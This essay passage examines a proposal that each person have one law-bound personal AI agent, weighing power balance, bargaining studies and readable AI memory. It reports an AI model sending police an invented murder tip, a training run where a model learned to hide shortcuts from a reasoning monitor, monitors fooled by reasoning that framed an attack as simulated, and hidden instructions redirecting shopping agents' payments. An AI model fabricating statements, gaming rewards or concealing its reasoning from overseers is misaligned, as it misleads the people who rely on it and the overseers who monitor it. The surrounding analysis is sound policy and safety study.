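One case from that report seems to illustrate the dispute between Russell and Pinker. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Haiku landed on a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia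 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip as saying "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description.

Anthropic's list of prohibitions didn't cover this case, as Russell would predict. A model that can write a plausible witness statement can presumably also work out, as Pinker would insist, that nobody wants a false one, but Haiku sent it anyway. McAllester's requirement to stay "within the law" would have covered this case in the many places where knowingly giving the police false information is a crime. A court would still have to work out how to decide what an AI knew or intended, a problem that O'Keefe and colleagues raise.

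### A memory that people can read

McAllester would guard against all this by making the machine's thoughts readable. In both years he predicted that strong AI would have a memory separate from the model, as an ordinary computer has a memory separate from its processor. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, would act as the processor. It would load entries from the memory, work on them and write new ones back.

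The entries would be plain text, or something that engineers could turn into text. McAllester wanted the text to be faithful, meaning that the machine would treat one entry as following from another exactly when a person reading both would agree that it follows. An entry such as "Tom has agreed to settle" couldn't then be a private code for something else. People could follow the machine's thinking by watching what passed in and out of memory, and could correct its beliefs by editing the entries. McAllester's 2023 slides put the mission in the processor, where edits to the memory couldn't change it.

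He also argued that developers have a commercial reason to build such a memory. Facts go out of date, and a machine that stores them outside the model can learn today's news by reading it. It may also need much less training data.

The design puts an advobot's mission in the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, which McAllester himself noted are difficult to interpret. Maria could therefore inspect every belief her advobot had and still not know its mission. Letting people edit those beliefs is also risky. If Tom could change his advobot's memory to read "landlords may invent repair bills", the advobot would invent one even if its mission were lawful. McAllester suggested that the law protect the truth of an advobot's beliefs, and this risk makes that protection seem much more necessary.

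Readable text also has to reflect what the machine is doing. Anthropic tested monitors that look for sabotage and severe recklessness in a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a different problem at Google. During a training run, a penalty for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

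Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly level. This was one small run, separate from any production model. Reading the model's reasoning would still have been worthwhile, since even at the end it mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

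People who can read an advobot's thoughts may want to improve them, which is a danger for McAllester's proposal. Maria might look in her advobot's memory, find a plan to frighten Tom's mother, and complain to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer then penalised such thoughts in training, the next version might be just as ruthless but record fewer of them in its memory.

McAllester hoped in 2024 that future architectures would be easier to interpret. At least one developer has gone the other way. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequential thinking. Anthropic has also found that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. A legislature that adopted the advobot restriction could require readable memory and forbid training against its contents, but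 McAllester's rule as written does neither.

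## Whether one advobot each would keep power in balance

Even if engineers could make every advobot do what its person asks and never break the law, some people could still use theirs to dominate others. McAllester relies on the number of advobots to prevent this, because they would oppose one another as the people they represent do.

Opposition from other people already limits what an ambitious person can do. If a man wants to run a town for his own benefit, everyone who would lose by it can vote against him, sue him or go on strike. If everyone had an advobot, he would be better at getting his way, but each of his opponents would also be better at stopping him.

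The two effects cancel out only if several conditions hold that McAllester doesn't mention. The advobots must be about equally capable and stay that way, with none improving itself until it is far ahead of the rest. Groups of them must not collude against everyone else. Defence must improve as fast as attack. And nobody can have an AGI outside the scheme, because its owner would have more help than one advobot provides.

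### Cheap bargaining

Krier, who heads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a fuller case for a society of personal advocates in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Krier builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal that left both better off. Usually, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result takes too much time and money. Krier thinks personal AI agents could remove most of that burden.

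One of his examples is a delivery truck that could drive past the home of a child with asthma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this shortcut saves the delivery firm $10 and twelve households live on the street. Eleven would accept the fumes for 50 cents each, but the child's parents want $6. The total is $11.50, so the truck takes the longer route. On a day when the child is away and her parents also want only 50 cents, the total falls to $6. The firm can then pay the street $8, which gives every household more than it asked for and leaves the firm $2 better off. No driver would negotiate with twelve households to save $10, but personal advocates could make the deal in a second.

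Easier bargaining supports McAllester's case because it helps people who are numerous but poor. A factory owner can ignore ten thousand neighbours who have no way to organise. Krier expects the neighbours' agents to form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for any extra pollution. Landlords' advobots could form coalitions too, but landlords have less to gain because there are fewer of them than tenants and they could already organise fairly easily.

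The outcome still depends on who starts with which rights. If the law let trucks use any street, the households would have to pay the firm to stay away. Krier accepts this, and notes that a poor farmer who needs cash might accept very little from a factory for the right to pollute. Krier would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics.

Large groups may also have trouble sticking to a deal. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an example in which every agreement among some of the parties is unstable, because the others can always offer a different one. Coase didn't think such examples undermined his practical point. But advobots might just break up their coalitions faster, since the instability in these examples doesn't come from slow or expensive talks.

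### When one attacker is enough

Krier doesn't think bargaining can stop somebody who wants to release a pathogen. He leaves that to the state, which also has to enforce the agents' contracts.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that a balance of power could help humanity survive even a superintelligence with bad goals, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak divides computing power into shares controlled by attackers, defenders and people who just want to make a profit. He thinks the present order can last as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'. He also expects the resources needed for an attack to rise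 faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

Barak's condition is that defenders have more power than attackers, which is different from everyone having equal power. States meet it today by keeping the police far better equipped than burglars. A million advobots would be a strong defence if the people they represent asked them to work on defence, but most people would probably rather have help with personal matters, such as their deposits.

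Defenders also have to act in time. If each of a million people independently had a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting a catastrophe (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. The other 999,999 people might oppose the attempt and have equally good advobots, but that wouldn't prevent it.

The legal limit could do more. If advobots' refusal to help, together with ordinary policing, stopped 99 percent of attempts, the chance that one got through would fall to about 1 percent a year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one success would still be about 39 percent. The real odds per person may be far lower, though real countries also have far more people. Either way, balance helps only if the legal limit holds, and an attacker with an AGI outside the scheme could ignore that limit.

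### Equal numbers, unequal computing

McAllester limits how many AGIs each person has but not how much computing each AGI can use. Suppose Tom lets 500 flats to 500 tenants. Everybody has one advobot, but Tom can pay for a thousand times as much computing as each tenant can. His advobot then has twice the computing of all his tenants' advobots together. The extra computing wouldn't make it a thousand times better at arguing with a tenant about scratches, because there is only so much to think about. But it could matter a great deal if Tom wanted to lobby the legislature or search tenancy law for loopholes.

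In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) expected money to upset the balance of power. He pointed out that people from fairly humble backgrounds, such as Bill Clinton, had risen by the quality of their minds, which nobody could buy. Once people can buy intelligence, he argued, the wealthy can use it to become wealthier and then buy more. Hibbard thought this would most likely create a wide gap, leaving ordinary people unable to compete and dependent on the compassion of the most intelligent.

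He also considered private AIs much like McAllester's. In his framework, an AI judges an outcome by a weighted sum of how much each person values it:

U = Σ c(d) × u(d)

Here u(d) is the value that person d puts on the outcome, c(d) is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A company's AI might weight people by the number of shares they own. An AI that serves a single person gives that person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. Such an AI is close to an advobot, except that an advobot must also obey the law.

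Hibbard described his politics as somewhat libertarian and called private AIs the libertarian approach, but he still considered them dangerous. He thought their goals would conflict, the competition might hurt people, and safety rules would be hard to enforce on so many systems. They would also have a reason to spy, since Tom's advobot could serve him better by learning everything it lawfully could about Maria, unless Tom cared about her privacy.

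Hibbard's own design learns everybody's values and gives them equal weight. He conceded that a single such system would have absolute power over humanity, which would tempt people to abuse it. He called the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma". McAllester's proposal avoids giving one system that much power, but it leaves many systems competing with each other.

Giving everyone an assistant might not produce many independent powers. Hibbard's book opens with an imaginary corporation, Omniscience, which gives everyone an electronic companion connected to one central AI. The AI comes to understand society better than any human can, and the chief executive tells it to maximize profits. The advobot restriction would forbid that central AI. But if most advobots ran on models from two or three companies, one hidden flaw could still make millions of them go wrong in the same way.

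Krier is less worried about inequality. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours, and suggests governments could pay for basic agents or give everybody a computing allowance. An allowance would protect Maria from having no advobot, or a very bad one, but it wouldn't stop Tom from buying more computing, which an AI can use in a way that a phone can't. The rich may also get good agents earlier. Gwern's guardian angel start-up would serve chief executives, researchers and other heavy users first and everyone else later.

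### What happened when AI agents bargained

Researchers have begun to measure how much a better AI helps in a negotiation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price and only the buyer knew the budget.

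The stronger model usually got the better deal. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer earned 9.5 percent less on average than a strong seller would have, and weak buyers facing a strong seller paid up to about 2 percent more, which would be a lot of money on a house. Weak models also made mistakes a sensible buyer would avoid. Some told the seller their budget and then accepted a price above retail, and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its budget in about 12 percent of cases. Zhu and colleagues used no human participants, so they couldn't test whether people would notice a bad deal.

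*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents for up to 100 invented customers dealt with agents for up to 300 invented businesses. The researchers tested how easily a dishonest business could fool each model, but didn't set customers with strong models against customers with weak ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards, made-up reviews and hidden instructions. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Because the customers were invented, there were again no real people who could notice a bad deal.

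Bansal and colleagues also found that the strong models favored the first business to make an offer. That business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones, and some models always took the first offer. Customers generally did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. These results cast some doubt on Krier's proposal, in which agents would compare the wishes of millions of people, though models newer than those of 2025 may do better.

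In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and which of their own belongings they wanted to sell. It then negotiated for them, with a budget of $100 each, without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus versions, but they rated the results of all four before learning which one was real.

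For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice any disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't significantly improve its prices.

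These were colleagues trading things like ping-pong balls, and Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive. Even so, the result is a problem for McAllester's proposal, because people are unlikely to correct an imbalance they can't see. If a weak advobot settles Maria's claim for $900, she may never learn that a stronger one would have got her $1,200.

### Whose advobot would run a company?

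McAllester expects AIs to run companies and armies. His rule would require these AIs to be somebody's personal advobots, but in his slides he doesn't say whose.

If a company relied on its chief executive's advobot, the obvious choice, the advobot would serve her requests rather than the shareholders' interests. If she asked it to get her the largest bonus the board could lawfully approve, it would try. McAllester wanted to remove the principal-agent problem between a person and an AI, but the older one between managers and owners would remain, and the manager would have a much cleverer helper. She could also resign and take the advobot, with its knowledge of how the company worked, with her.

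A company could instead use its employees' advobots by writing into their contracts what they must ask for. A firm with ten thousand employees would then direct ten thousand advobots against Maria's one. To get more AGI, it would have to hire more people, even if it needed only their advobots, which would spread some of its profits around.

The danger is greater with armies. Hibbard warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. A coup is illegal, so a general's advobot ought to refuse to help with one. But in a constitutional crisis both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and the advobot would have to decide which was right.

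People could also lose power without any person or AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. As AI replaces human workers, institutions have less reason to serve people, and votes and consumer choices may count for less. If Maria had nothing that others wanted, her advobot could represent her very well and still get her very little.

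The advobot restriction might soften this. If AGI could exist only as one advobot per person, and Maria could hire hers out, she would have something valuable to sell. But if most of the value came from the computing, most of the income would probably go to whoever owned the computers.

### Other countries and downloadable models

The restriction is a law, and McAllester's slides don't mention a treaty. A country that adopted it would still have to compete with foreign companies and armies whose AIs served them directly. If those AIs were as useful as he expects, the country would face pressure to drop the restriction. Hibbard feared that corporations or nations barely able to build a superintelligent AI might cut corners on its ethics.

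Downloadable models would be hard to control even within one country. Anyone with a copy can train it towards a different goal, and the government can't recall the copies. Computing equal to a thousand advobots might use enough hardware and electricity for inspectors to find it, but a single illegal AGI could be much easier to hide.

Some cheating might be tolerable if Barak is right. If well-behaved AIs have far more computing power than the others, he expects them to discover dangerous technologies first, which would leave time to prepare. Somebody would have to organise and pay for that work, most naturally a government, but under McAllester's rule a government couldn't have its own AGI.
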